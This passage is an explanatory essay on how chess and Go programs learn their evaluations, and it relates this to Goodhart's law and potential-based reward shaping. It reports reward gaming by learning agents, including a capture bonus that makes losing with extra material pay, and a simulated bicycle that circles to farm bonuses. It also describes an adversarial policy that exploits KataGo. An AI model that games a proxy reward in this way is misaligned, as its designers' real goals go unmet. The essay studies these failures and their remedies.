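The gradient $\nabla v_t$ measures how much the prediction would change if each weight rose slightly, so the weights with the most influence change the most. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how far ahead the program looks for its target. Each prediction moves only towards the next one when $\lambda = 0$, but when $\lambda = 1$ the differences add up to $v_N - v_t$, so every prediction moves towards the final result.

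In a small invented game, every piece starts with a value of 1, and a material lead of $x$ gives a predicted winning chance of $1/(1+e^{-x})$. White has a queen against a rook, which the program scores as level, so White's predicted chance is 50%. White then wins a pawn, which raises the prediction to 73%, and goes on to win the game. The difference between the two predictions is 0.23, and the difference between the second prediction and the result, counted as 1, is 0.27. With a learning rate of 1, much higher than anyone would use in practice, the new values are as follows.

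| Piece | Before | After, $\lambda=0$ | After, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Rook | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Pawn | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

One game has raised the queen's value above the rook's, although the program started with no information about either piece. With $\lambda = 0$, a result takes many games to affect the evaluations of early positions. With $\lambda = 1$, it affects them immediately, but a late blunder then lowers the evaluation of every position before it. Most programs use a value in between.

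### Piece values from self-play

Don Beal and Martin Smith, who had earlier made a chess program that scored positions at random, tested whether temporal difference learning could find piece values from scratch. Smith (2000) describes the experiments in *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*. The program started with every piece worth 1 and played 10,000 games against itself, with $\lambda = 0.95$. It had no positional terms, so it chose at random between moves that led to equal material.

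The program learned from the position at the end of the best line its search had found, because exchanges distort the material balance. The order of the piece values settled within a few hundred games. The next table gives the average values from five runs at each search depth, with the pawn set to 1. The last column is the score in 2,000-game matches against a program that used the values 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9 and searched to the same depth.

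| Half-moves searched | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | Match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 2.11 | 3.34 | 7.26 | 54% |
| 2 | 2.75 | 3.52 | 4.84 | 11.04 | 54% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.31 | 3.88 | 8.08 | 60% |
| 4 | 2.72 | 3.38 | 4.97 | 11.49 | 59% |
| 5 | 2.14 | 2.49 | 4.06 | 8.11 | 63% |
| 6 | 2.91 | 3.49 | 5.08 | 10.68 | 62% |

The program using the learned values beat the one using the customary values at every search depth. At four half-moves, its score of 59% corresponds to a lead of about 60 rating points. The two sets of values differ, for example, on trading a queen for two rooks. The customary values make the two rooks worth a pawn more than the queen, while the values learned at depth 4 make the queen worth 1.5 pawns more than the rooks. The program using the customary values would therefore favor giving up a queen for two rooks, and the other would favor giving up two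 rooks for a queen.

The values also depend on the search. The learned value of a knight is 2.7 pawns or more at even search depths but only about 2 at odd ones, yet both sets of values beat the textbook values. Smith suggests that the evaluation favours one side depending on who moves last, as happens with other errors in minimax. The best fixed values for a program therefore partly correct for how it searches, so 1.75 is not a measure of what a knight is worth in chess itself. Smith also warns that the best values may change when a program has positional terms.

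The program needed some search to learn useful piece values, because values learned from game results can only reflect what the players are able to do with the pieces. When it chose its moves at random, it learned nothing useful in 10,000 games. When it looked one half-move ahead but didn't follow captures to the end, it learned slowly and erratically, apparently because the side with more material played too badly to win.

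### KnightCap

KnightCap, a chess program from the late 1990s, started with the piece values and learned almost everything else. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver set its pawn to 1, knight and bishop to 4, rook to 6 and queen to 12, and all its positional weights to zero (*Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, 2000). They then connected it to an internet chess server, where it played people and other programs.

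Over its first 25 games, with learning switched off, KnightCap had a rating of about 1650. It made no short-term tactical errors but was, in the researchers' words, "positionally completely ignorant". The researchers then switched on learning, and after 308 games over three days KnightCap's rating was 2150, about the level of a human master. If both ratings are accurate, the new version would score about 95% against the old one.

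Training could also change the piece values, except the pawn's, so positional knowledge probably accounts for most of the gain but perhaps not all of it. With all positional weights at zero, KnightCap could not choose between positions with equal material, and even a small weight for castling or a doubled pawn let it choose in thousands of such cases. Material alone, combined with a decent search, was enough for it to play like a fairly good club player, and the next 500 rating points came from terms that were mostly about where the pieces stood.

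Like Samuel, Baxter and colleagues had to stop their program, KnightCap, from learning from its opponents' blunders. A fall in the score usually means that the program's earlier evaluation was wrong, but a rise may mean only that the opponent made a mistake. Samuel therefore made smaller corrections after a rise, and KnightCap ignored rises unless it had predicted the opponent's move.

The starting point and the opponents both mattered a great deal.

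| Start | Opponents | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece values, other weights zero | Players on the server | 308 | Rating rose from 1650 to 2150 |
| Every weight equal to a pawn | Players on the server | Over 1,000 | Rating rose from 1250 to 1550 |
| Piece values, other weights zero | Itself | 600 | Scored 11% against the version trained on the server |

The second row shows that the method couldn't quickly correct bad starting values. It doesn't show how much the piece values alone were worth, because the researchers also set every positional weight to a full pawn, which is far too high for most of them. Self-play worked less well for KnightCap than in Smith's experiments, where the program chose randomly among equal moves and so reached many kinds of position. KnightCap always played the same move in the same position, so its games against itself were much alike. Players on the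 server also punished mistakes that KnightCap wouldn't have detected.

KnightCap's evaluation was slow, and even after learning its weights from play, the program routinely lost to faster ones that searched more deeply. The researchers doubted that any change to the evaluation could fix this, because the evaluation would have to detect upcoming tactics without searching.

### What AlphaZero's network learned first

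Samuel, Smith and the KnightCap team all chose the features themselves and had the program learn only the weights. AlphaZero's neural network was given no list of features and learned to predict good moves and the final result from the board alone. The piece values derived from its games are close to the customary ones, which shows that material mattered to its play, but they don't show what the network had learned or in what order.

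McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts inside AlphaZero's network at many stages of training. They used hand-written chess programs to define these concepts, which was convenient because an evaluation such as Stockfish's calculates separate scores for material, mobility, king safety and so on.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" tests whether chess concepts can be recovered from the network's internal activity. For a large set of positions, the researchers looked for a weighted sum of a few of one layer's outputs that matched, for example, Stockfish's mobility score. If such a sum matches the score better when it uses an inner layer than when it uses the raw board, the network has computed something related to mobility. This was true of many concepts. Many of them appeared at about the same point early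 in training, when the program's choice of moves was also changing quickly, and a second training run developed in much the same way.

The second method asked which concepts could predict the network's own score. At each stage of training, the researchers fitted a formula of the form

$$
v(P)\approx w_0+\sum_i w_i\,c_i(P),
$$

where $v(P)$ is the network's score for position $P$ and each $c_i$ is one of the human concepts. A large weight for material at some stage means that a change in material goes with a large change in the network's score, when the other concepts stay the same.

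Early in training, material was the main predictor of the network's score, and mobility and king safety became important only relatively late. The two results are consistent if the network could already compute something like mobility before its score made much use of it. The order is similar to KnightCap's, although AlphaZero was not given initial piece values. It is also the order to expect from a learner that plays badly at first, because when both players often leave pieces to be taken, the result depends mostly on who loses more of them, and a few extra available moves for a bishop hardly matter.

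McGrath and colleagues point out that their methods find correlations and can't show that the network uses a concept to reach its score. Mobility and material are also correlated, since a queen adds a dozen moves, so the weight for one depends on whether the formula includes the other. The human concepts captured only part of the network's knowledge.

### Small networks that a search can afford

AlphaZero's network was too slow for a program like Stockfish, which examines millions of positions per second. In 2018, the shogi programmer Yu Nasu proposed a type of network that is fast enough, known as NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". (Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess.)

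The inputs are simple yes-or-no facts, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Each fact $i$ has its own list of learned numbers $u_i$, and the first layer adds up the lists for all the facts that are true of the position:

$$
a(P)=b+\sum_{i\in P}u_i ,
$$

where $b$ is a constant list. A few small layers then turn $a(P)$ into a score. If each list held only one number and there were no further layers, this would be an ordinary piece-square table, with a fixed value for each piece on each square.

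Most of the calculation is in the first layer, and a search can avoid repeating it. When a white knight moves from g1 to f3, only two facts change, so

$$
a(P')=a(P)-u_{\text{knight g1}}+u_{\text{knight f3}} .
$$

Suppose there are 30 pieces and each list has 1,000 numbers. Adding up the lists from scratch takes about 30,000 additions, while updating the total after a move takes 2,000. A capture takes 3,000, because the captured piece's list must also be subtracted. Updating works well in a minimax search because each position differs from the one before it by a single move.

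The later layers let the network go beyond a sum of separate values. One unit can detect, for example, whether Black's bishop on g7 attacks a white knight on c3, which no piece-square table can do. Let $B$ and $N$ be 1 if the bishop and the knight are on those squares and 0 if they aren't, and let $O$ be the number of pieces on f6, e5 and d4. The unit

$$
\max(0,\;B+N-1-O)
$$

equals 1 if both pieces are there and the diagonal between them is open, and 0 in every other case. The network can then lower White's score by some amount whenever the unit is 1. Nobody has to write such a unit by hand, because training adjusts the numbers until the scores fit. But a small network has room for only a limited number of units, and the same attack between two other squares needs different weights.

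Many NNUE designs therefore give the network more specific facts. One common version combines each fact with the position of a king, so "knight on f3, own king on g1" and "knight on f3, own king on c1" have separate lists. Combining 640 piece-and-square pairs with 64 king squares gives 40,960 facts. However, the program has to add up the lists again when that king moves.

The network also needs a target score for each training position. Developers can use the result of the game, the score from a search, or a mixture,

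$$
\text{target}=\lambda\,p+(1-\lambda)\,r ,
$$

where $p$ is the winning chance implied by the score and $r$ is the result. This is the same compromise as in temporal-difference learning. A result is a true fact about the game but depends on later blunders, while a score is less noisy but repeats the mistakes of whatever produced it.

### Stockfish without a hand-written evaluation

Stockfish adopted such a network in version 12, released in 2020. According to Stockfish's announcement, the new version typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11, where a pair is two games from the same opening with colours reversed. The improvement came from both the network and related tuning of the rest of the program, according to the announcement.

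The hand-written evaluation stayed in Stockfish for more than three years. According to the release notes, version 16.1 removed it in 2024 and still gained up to 27 rating points over its predecessor. That version also added a second, smaller network to save time in positions that were easy to judge. Stockfish chose between the two networks with a simple count of material, so it still used the old piece values to decide which network would score a position.

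Stockfish 18, from 2026, gave the network "threat inputs", facts about which pieces are under attack. Previously, the network had to work these out from the positions of the pieces, one line of attack at a time. Stockfish's developers trained the network on more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela Chess Zero, whose bigger network learned from its own games. Stockfish's small network therefore learns largely by imitating Leela's.

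The next release, version 19, gained up to another 44 rating points. It dropped some redundant threat inputs and added inputs for pairs of pawns. Removing the smaller network, a shortcut that had sometimes "underperformed", improved play. According to Stockfish's developers, Leela's network now rescores all of the hundreds of billions of training positions.

These inputs resemble parts of the old hand-written evaluation, which scored threats separately and had many pawn terms that depended on the relative positions of two pawns. People again choose some of the features, as Samuel did, while training determines what they are worth.

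Stockfish still uses fixed piece values in its search to decide which captures to examine. Suppose the search has already found a line that scores +1 for White, and it then reaches another position that the network scores at −4. Capturing a knight would bring White to about −1. Adding a safety margin of one pawn leaves the score below +1, so the program can skip the capture. Capturing a queen would bring White to about +5, so the program examines it. The program uses similar sums to judge whether a series of captures on one square is likely to lose material, and to try a pawn's capture of a queen before a queen's capture of a pawn.

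Rough piece values are good enough for choosing which captures to search. If the knight's value is half a pawn too high, the program wastes a little time on captures that don't work. If it is too low, the program may miss a good capture at that point, though a deeper search will often find it. In the evaluation, the same error would affect every comparison between a knight and three pawns. Stockfish also still uses piece values to convert its scores into winning chances.

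Learned scores still need correction. Version 18 scores fortresses better partly because of a method called *correction history*. If the search repeatedly scores positions with a certain feature, such as a particular arrangement of pawns, lower than the network does, the program lowers its scores for similar positions.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Learned evaluations can make striking errors in Go, where players take turns placing stones and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading Go program, learned from self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a second program trained only to beat KataGo. This second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to human amateurs.

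The attacker's main strategy is to let KataGo form a ring around a group of the attacker's stones, then slowly enclose the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe and its own win as nearly certain until it is too late to save the stones. The attacker then captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game. Search doesn't correct the error in time because the capture is many moves away and every position on the way there has the same misleading score.

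Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat KataGo and other strong Go programs without a computer's help. Its success against several programs suggests a weakness in how such networks learn to judge groups of stones. Strong players seldom build these rings, so self-play provides few examples of them.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). One trained KataGo on hand-made positions containing such rings, another alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, and the third used a different type of network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring.

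## Piece values as a case of Goodhart's law

KataGo's attackers win by steering the game towards positions that its network scores wrongly. This kind of failure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975, writing about British monetary policy, he said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the better-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

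### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Neither wording explains why the regularity collapses. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides some of them further. Each of the four has an imperfect counterpart in chess.

*Regressional* failure requires only a noisy proxy, because choosing the highest value also favours large positive errors. This is the optimiser's curse, and the highest-scoring move is still the program's best choice despite it. Piece values fit this category only loosely, because a material count contains no random noise and its error is the same whenever the same position comes up.

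*Extremal* failure happens when the proxy reaches values far outside the range where people saw it track the goal. To put numbers on Garrabrant's statistical example, suppose the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.8, both are measured in standard deviations from the average, and no possible case lies more than 5 units from the centre. Cases with a proxy value of 3 have an average goal value of about 2.4. At a proxy value of 4.5, the goal can't exceed 2.2, and at 5 it has to be 0, because the limit on what is possible matters more than the correlation at these extremes.

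Piece values can fail in extreme positions, such as three queens against seven knights. The usual 9 points for a queen roughly allow for the two or three enemy knights it normally faces, but not for seven. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an insufficient model. They distinguish it from a change of regime, where the relationship itself differs at the extreme, as in a fortress. But extreme material leads in chess are usually the most reliable. A player a queen ahead wins far more often than a player a pawn ahead, and the exceptions occur only in unusual positions.

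*Causal* failure happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. Turing's laundry example illustrates this for mobility. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a sign of such a failure is that it disappears when people select cases that already have a high proxy value instead of raising the value themselves. Positions from master games in which White has more moves tend to be good for White, but bringing the queen out to h5 on the second move to increase the count doesn't make White's position good. Garrabrant wrote that he couldn't think of a good example from AI, and a program that maximises its move count may be one. The fit is imperfect because extra moves do help to win games, so only part of the correlation is misleading.

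*Adversarial* failure involves someone else with a different goal. Friedel exploited a chess computer's piece values by leaving its doomed knight alone while the computer threw away pawns to protect it. In Garrabrant's account, optimising a proxy gives other people a reason to game it, but a chess opponent has a reason to cause trouble from the first move, whatever the program measures. Minimax search allows for a hostile opponent, but it assumes the opponent is trying to lower the program's score. A real opponent is trying to win, which is a different aim wherever the score is wrong.

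*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful and that the original law doesn't seem to be about regressional failure. Chess supports the second objection, because if every imperfect estimate counts as a case of Goodhart's law, then so does every evaluation function, including those in programs that play better than any human. The interesting cases are those where optimizing the proxy harder produces worse results.

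### An estimate or a goal

In Shannon's design, piece values are only an estimate, and any checkmate that the search finds outweighs them. A deeper search replaces more of the estimates with real results.

If the program's actual goal were to win material, it would take a queen rather than give checkmate. Searching further would make it better at capturing pieces but not at winning the game.

Programmers face this choice directly in *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For chess, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw or an unfinished game. A program that starts by playing at random learns little from this, because it gets one result for dozens of moves. Small rewards for captures would give it more frequent feedback, but the standard textbook on reinforcement learning warns against them because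 the program might learn to take pieces even at the cost of losing the game.

A little arithmetic shows when this happens. Let the bonus be $c$ for each point of material captured. Taking a queen and losing the game earns $9c-1$, while declining the queen and winning earns 1. Losing pays better when

$$
9c - 1 > 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c > \tfrac{2}{9}\approx 0.22 .
$$

Smaller bonuses can also add up to more than a win. A player who captures everything except the king and one pawn, 38 points in all, and then loses when that pawn promotes, earns $38c-1$. This is more than a win without captures earns if $c$ is above about 0.053. A program might also deliberately let an enemy pawn promote, because capturing the new queen earns nine times as much as capturing the pawn.

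These thresholds assume that each choice has a certain outcome, but usually a choice only changes the program's chance of winning. If every game it doesn't win is a loss, a percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02, so the program will give up as many as $450c$ percentage points to capture a queen.

| Bonus per point of material | Winning chance it will give up for a pawn | Winning chance it will give up for a queen |
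|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.05 | 2.5 points | 22.5 points |
| 0.10 | 5 points | 45 points |
| 0.20 | 10 points | 90 points |

A bonus well below 0.22 therefore still distorts play, just by less.

### A bonus that cancels out

The capture bonus is flawed because it has no penalty for losing pieces, so an even trade of queens earns $9c$. Subtracting $c$ for each point lost fixes this, and the bonuses over a whole game then add up to $c$ times the change in the material balance between the first position and the last. But a player who is a queen ahead at checkmate still keeps $9c$. To remove this last incentive, the program has to subtract $c$ times its material lead when the game ends.

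Ng, Harada and Russell put this idea into general form in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Their method, *potential-based shaping*, gives every position $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ earns the bonus

$$
F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),
$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount, a factor of at most 1 by which the learner reduces the worth of a reward for each step of delay. Over a game of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

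$$
\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]
=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).
$$

Each potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If the potential is zero at the end of the game, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting position. This shifts the total for every way of playing by the same amount, so it doesn't change which one is best.

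The next table applies this to the choice about the queen. Material is level beforehand, there is no discount, and the bonus is 0.25 per point, which is above the danger threshold.

| | Takes the queen and loses | Declines and wins |
|---|---|---|
| Result | −1 | +1 |
| Capture bonus | +2.25 | 0 |
| **Total with the capture bonus** | **+1.25** | **+1** |
| Shaping bonus for the capture | +2.25 | 0 |
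| Shaping bonus when the game ends | −2.25 | 0 |
| **Total with shaping** | **−1** | **+1** |

The learner still gets an immediate signal that taking a queen is usually good, but it can't profit from the queen unless it wins.

The guarantee requires the potential to be a function of the position alone, which rules out a bonus for the act of capturing. The potential must also be zero at the end of the game, or the player keeps a reward for losing with extra material. Finally, the bonus must use the learner's discount. Suppose that discount is 0.99, but the programmer uses the plain difference $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ as the bonus. A learner that takes the queen now and loses 100 steps later gains 2.25 immediately. Discounting shrinks the later deduction of that bonus to 0.82 and the penalty for losing to 0.37, so the total is +1.06, compared with 0.37 for a win after 100 steps.

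Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of bonus, apart from rescaling the rewards, can make a worse way of playing look best in some task, unless one assumes more about the task. In a well-known failure, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned a bonus for progress towards a goal and rode in circles to collect it repeatedly. A potential prevents this because a loop ends where it began, so the bonuses around it add up to zero when there is no discount. Captures in chess are mostly permanent, which limits such loops, but a bonus for each disc flipped in Othello would be riskier because the same disc can flip many times.

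### Shaping with two players

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) note that the original guarantee covers one learner in a fixed environment. Chess fits if the opponent always follows the same rule for choosing moves. The opponent's reply is then part of the environment, and one step runs from one of White's turns to the next. If White takes a guarded pawn with the queen and Black recaptures, the potential falls by a net 8 points.

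In self-play, both players keep changing. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) addresses this kind of case. Whatever the two players do, the cancellation leaves each player's total shifted by a constant, so a best reply to any strategy is still a best reply. Perfect play in the original game is therefore also perfect play in the shaped game.

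This guarantee applies to the best way of playing, not to what a program will have learned after a limited number of games. A sacrifice like Morphy's brings an immediate penalty and is rewarded only when the game is won, so a material potential may discourage a program from trying it often enough to learn that it works. Shaping may also help less than hoped. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that learning was only marginally faster with potential-based bonuses than with ordinary ones, although it was much less sensitive to the size of the bonuses.

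A simpler way to give a learner the same knowledge is to put it in the learner's starting estimates. The textbook that warns against rewarding captures recommends this method. For a basic learner that stores a separate estimate for every move in every position, adding the potential to the starting estimates has the same effect as shaping. KnightCap used piece values in much this way.

### How far to push a proxy

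When a program treats a proxy as its goal, its results may improve before they get worse. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, happiness and beauty, that also works for chess. Let $x \ge 0$ be White's material and $y \ge 0$ White's activity, and let the true value of the position be $x+y$. To limit how much of both White can have, suppose that $2^x+2^y$ can't exceed 20. The program starts with 2 units of each and tries to increase only its material.

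| Stage | Material | Activity | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Most material without giving up activity | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Most material possible | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

White gains the first 2 units of material without losing any activity, but loses all its activity to gain the last quarter of a unit. The program still ends up slightly better off than it began, but it would have finished worse off if it had started with 3 units each of material and activity, for a true value of 6.

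Neth's analysis builds on a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. If every feature uses some of a limited resource, maximising a proxy drives every feature the proxy omits to its lowest possible level. Neth points out that this doesn't prove harm, since the lowest level may be tolerable. Harm does follow, he adds, if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Chess meets these assumptions only some of the time. Material and activity often rise together, since extra pieces bring extra moves, but they conflict when a player uses moves to capture distant pawns while the opponent attacks.

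Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) tested for this rise and fall in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They built thousands of small artificial tasks, such as finding a way across a grid, and mixed each true reward with a second random reward to make a proxy. As they optimised the proxy more strongly, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This shows that the effect is neither rare nor inevitable, but the percentage depends on the tasks and settings they chose, so it isn't an estimate for chess or anything else.

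In their geometric explanation, each way of playing corresponds to a point that records how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than a right angle from the true reward's, the true reward rises at first. Once the point hits a face, it has to move along that face, which can take it away from the true goal, as happens between the last two rows of the table. This is less likely when the angle is small. The angle is zero exactly when both rewards rank all ways of playing in the same order, which potential-based shaping achieves.

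Karwowski and colleagues used this picture to derive a rule for stopping training before the true reward can fall. They also cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that, in any environment, increasing any non-trivial proxy can reduce the true reward.

### Large errors and very high scores

Even without such trade-offs, a proxy can fail if its errors are sometimes very large. According to Arbital, nobody has yet given convincing conditions for when optimising a proxy does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang partly answer this by showing that, when the proxy equals the goal plus an independent error, the outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

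A simplified version for chess needs only Bayes's rule. Suppose half of all positions are wins and half are losses. Wins score +1 and losses −1, plus an error whose probability density is $f$. The odds that a position with score $m$ is a win are then

$$
\frac{f(m-1)}{f(m+1)} .
$$

The next table compares three kinds of error: normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, exponential errors with density proportional to $e^{-|x|}$, and power-law errors with density proportional to $(3+x^2)^{-2}$.

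| Score | Chance of a win, normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 88% | 88% | 84% |
| +2 | 98% | 88% | 90% |
| +3 | 99.8% | 88% | 88% |
| +10 | Almost 100% | 88% | 69% |
| +30 | Almost 100% | 88% | 57% |

If errors in the score are normally distributed, a higher score always indicates a better position on average. If they are exponentially distributed, scores above +1 give no further information. If they follow a power law, a very high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from a winning position, so a program that picks the highest score does worse than one that picks a score of +2.

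El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for a goal that varies continuously between 0 and 1, and they call the last pattern a *strong* Goodhart's law. When large errors are common enough, a high correlation between proxy and goal gives little protection. They estimate that a correlation of 0.99 is no longer enough if one selects fewer than the top 14% of options, and that selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

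Ordinary chess looks more like the first column, since wins become more certain as Stockfish scores rise. The Penrose position, a draw that programs scored as a huge lead for Black, belongs in the last column. Such positions are too rare in normal games to affect the averages much, but an opponent who can reach them deliberately can make them occur more often. The errors also depend on the position, because a blocked board lowers the value of all the trapped pieces at once.

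How far the new games differ from the old ones can be put into a formula. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proved a guarantee of this kind in 2025, and a simple version takes only a few lines. Take the games on which somebody fitted the piece values, and measure the proxy and the goal in standard deviations, with correlation $r$ between them. The proxy is then $r$ times the goal, plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that has no correlation with the goal. Let $w$ be how many times more frequent a game is under the new player than it was in the old sample, and let $D$ be the standard deviation of $w$ over the old games. The average of the remainder can rise by at most $D$. If the new player raises the average proxy by $m$, the average goal therefore rises by at least

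$$
\frac{m-D\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}.
$$

With $r=0.8$, $m=0.5$ and $D=0.6$, the goal improves by at least 0.175. But $D$ grows quickly when a player seeks out rare positions. If one kind of game made up 1% of the old sample and makes up 10% of the new player's games, $D$ is 0.9, and the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. The formula therefore gives some assurance about piece values fitted to human games if a program plays roughly like a human, but almost none if it seeks out positions such as three queens against seven knights.

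### What chess can stand for

Chess is a convenient model of these problems because every game ends with an undisputed result. Smith could therefore check his program's learned piece values against the textbook ones. Neth's examples from ordinary life are harder to check because their goals have no final score. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, people use step counts for health, and governments use GDP for welfare.

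The lack of a final score rules out several remedies. Neth suggests optimising a proxy until things start to get worse, then stopping to look for a better one, but he acknowledges that this is difficult when the damage appears late or has other possible causes. A chess programmer can avoid both difficulties by changing one piece value and playing thousands of games between the two versions. Potential-based shaping also depends on the final result. Without a reward for winning, every game that starts from the same position earns the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the learner can't use the total to choose between moves.

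Chess also has rules that the players can't change. A program that captures too many pieces loses games, but it doesn't change what counts as winning. El-Mhamdi and Hoang are most worried about algorithms that alter the world they operate in, such as recommendation systems that change what their users like.

Programmers usually want a program that plays well against anyone, and even in chess and Go, a win is only evidence of that. The program trained to beat KataGo loses to human amateurs. Its reward measured wins against KataGo perfectly, but those wins were a poor proxy for general strength.

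Some philosophers think proxies distort our values simply by leaving things out. Neth attributes this view to Nguyen, who calls the process *value capture*. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but doubts that using a proxy is itself the mistake, since the true value may be too complicated to measure. He suggests comparing two costs. If $u$ is the true value and $s^*$ is the state that the proxy leads to, maximising the true value is worthwhile only if finding it costs less than

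$$
\max_s u(s)-u(s^*).
$$

In the example with material and activity, this loss is $6.64-4.25=2.39$. In real chess, it can't exceed the difference between a win and a loss, and no computer could calculate the game value of most positions in any reasonable time, so using a proxy is clearly justified on this test.

Chess programmers kept replacing their proxy, from Shannon's formula to today's networks, so the comparison doesn't justify keeping the same proxy forever. Neth considers changing the proxy over time a partial remedy for proxy failure in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that such changes can even lead to the best possible state, but only if one can measure how much each feature contributes to the true value. Chess programmers can estimate this from game results. For most of the goals Neth has in mind, people use a proxy because they can't make that measurement.
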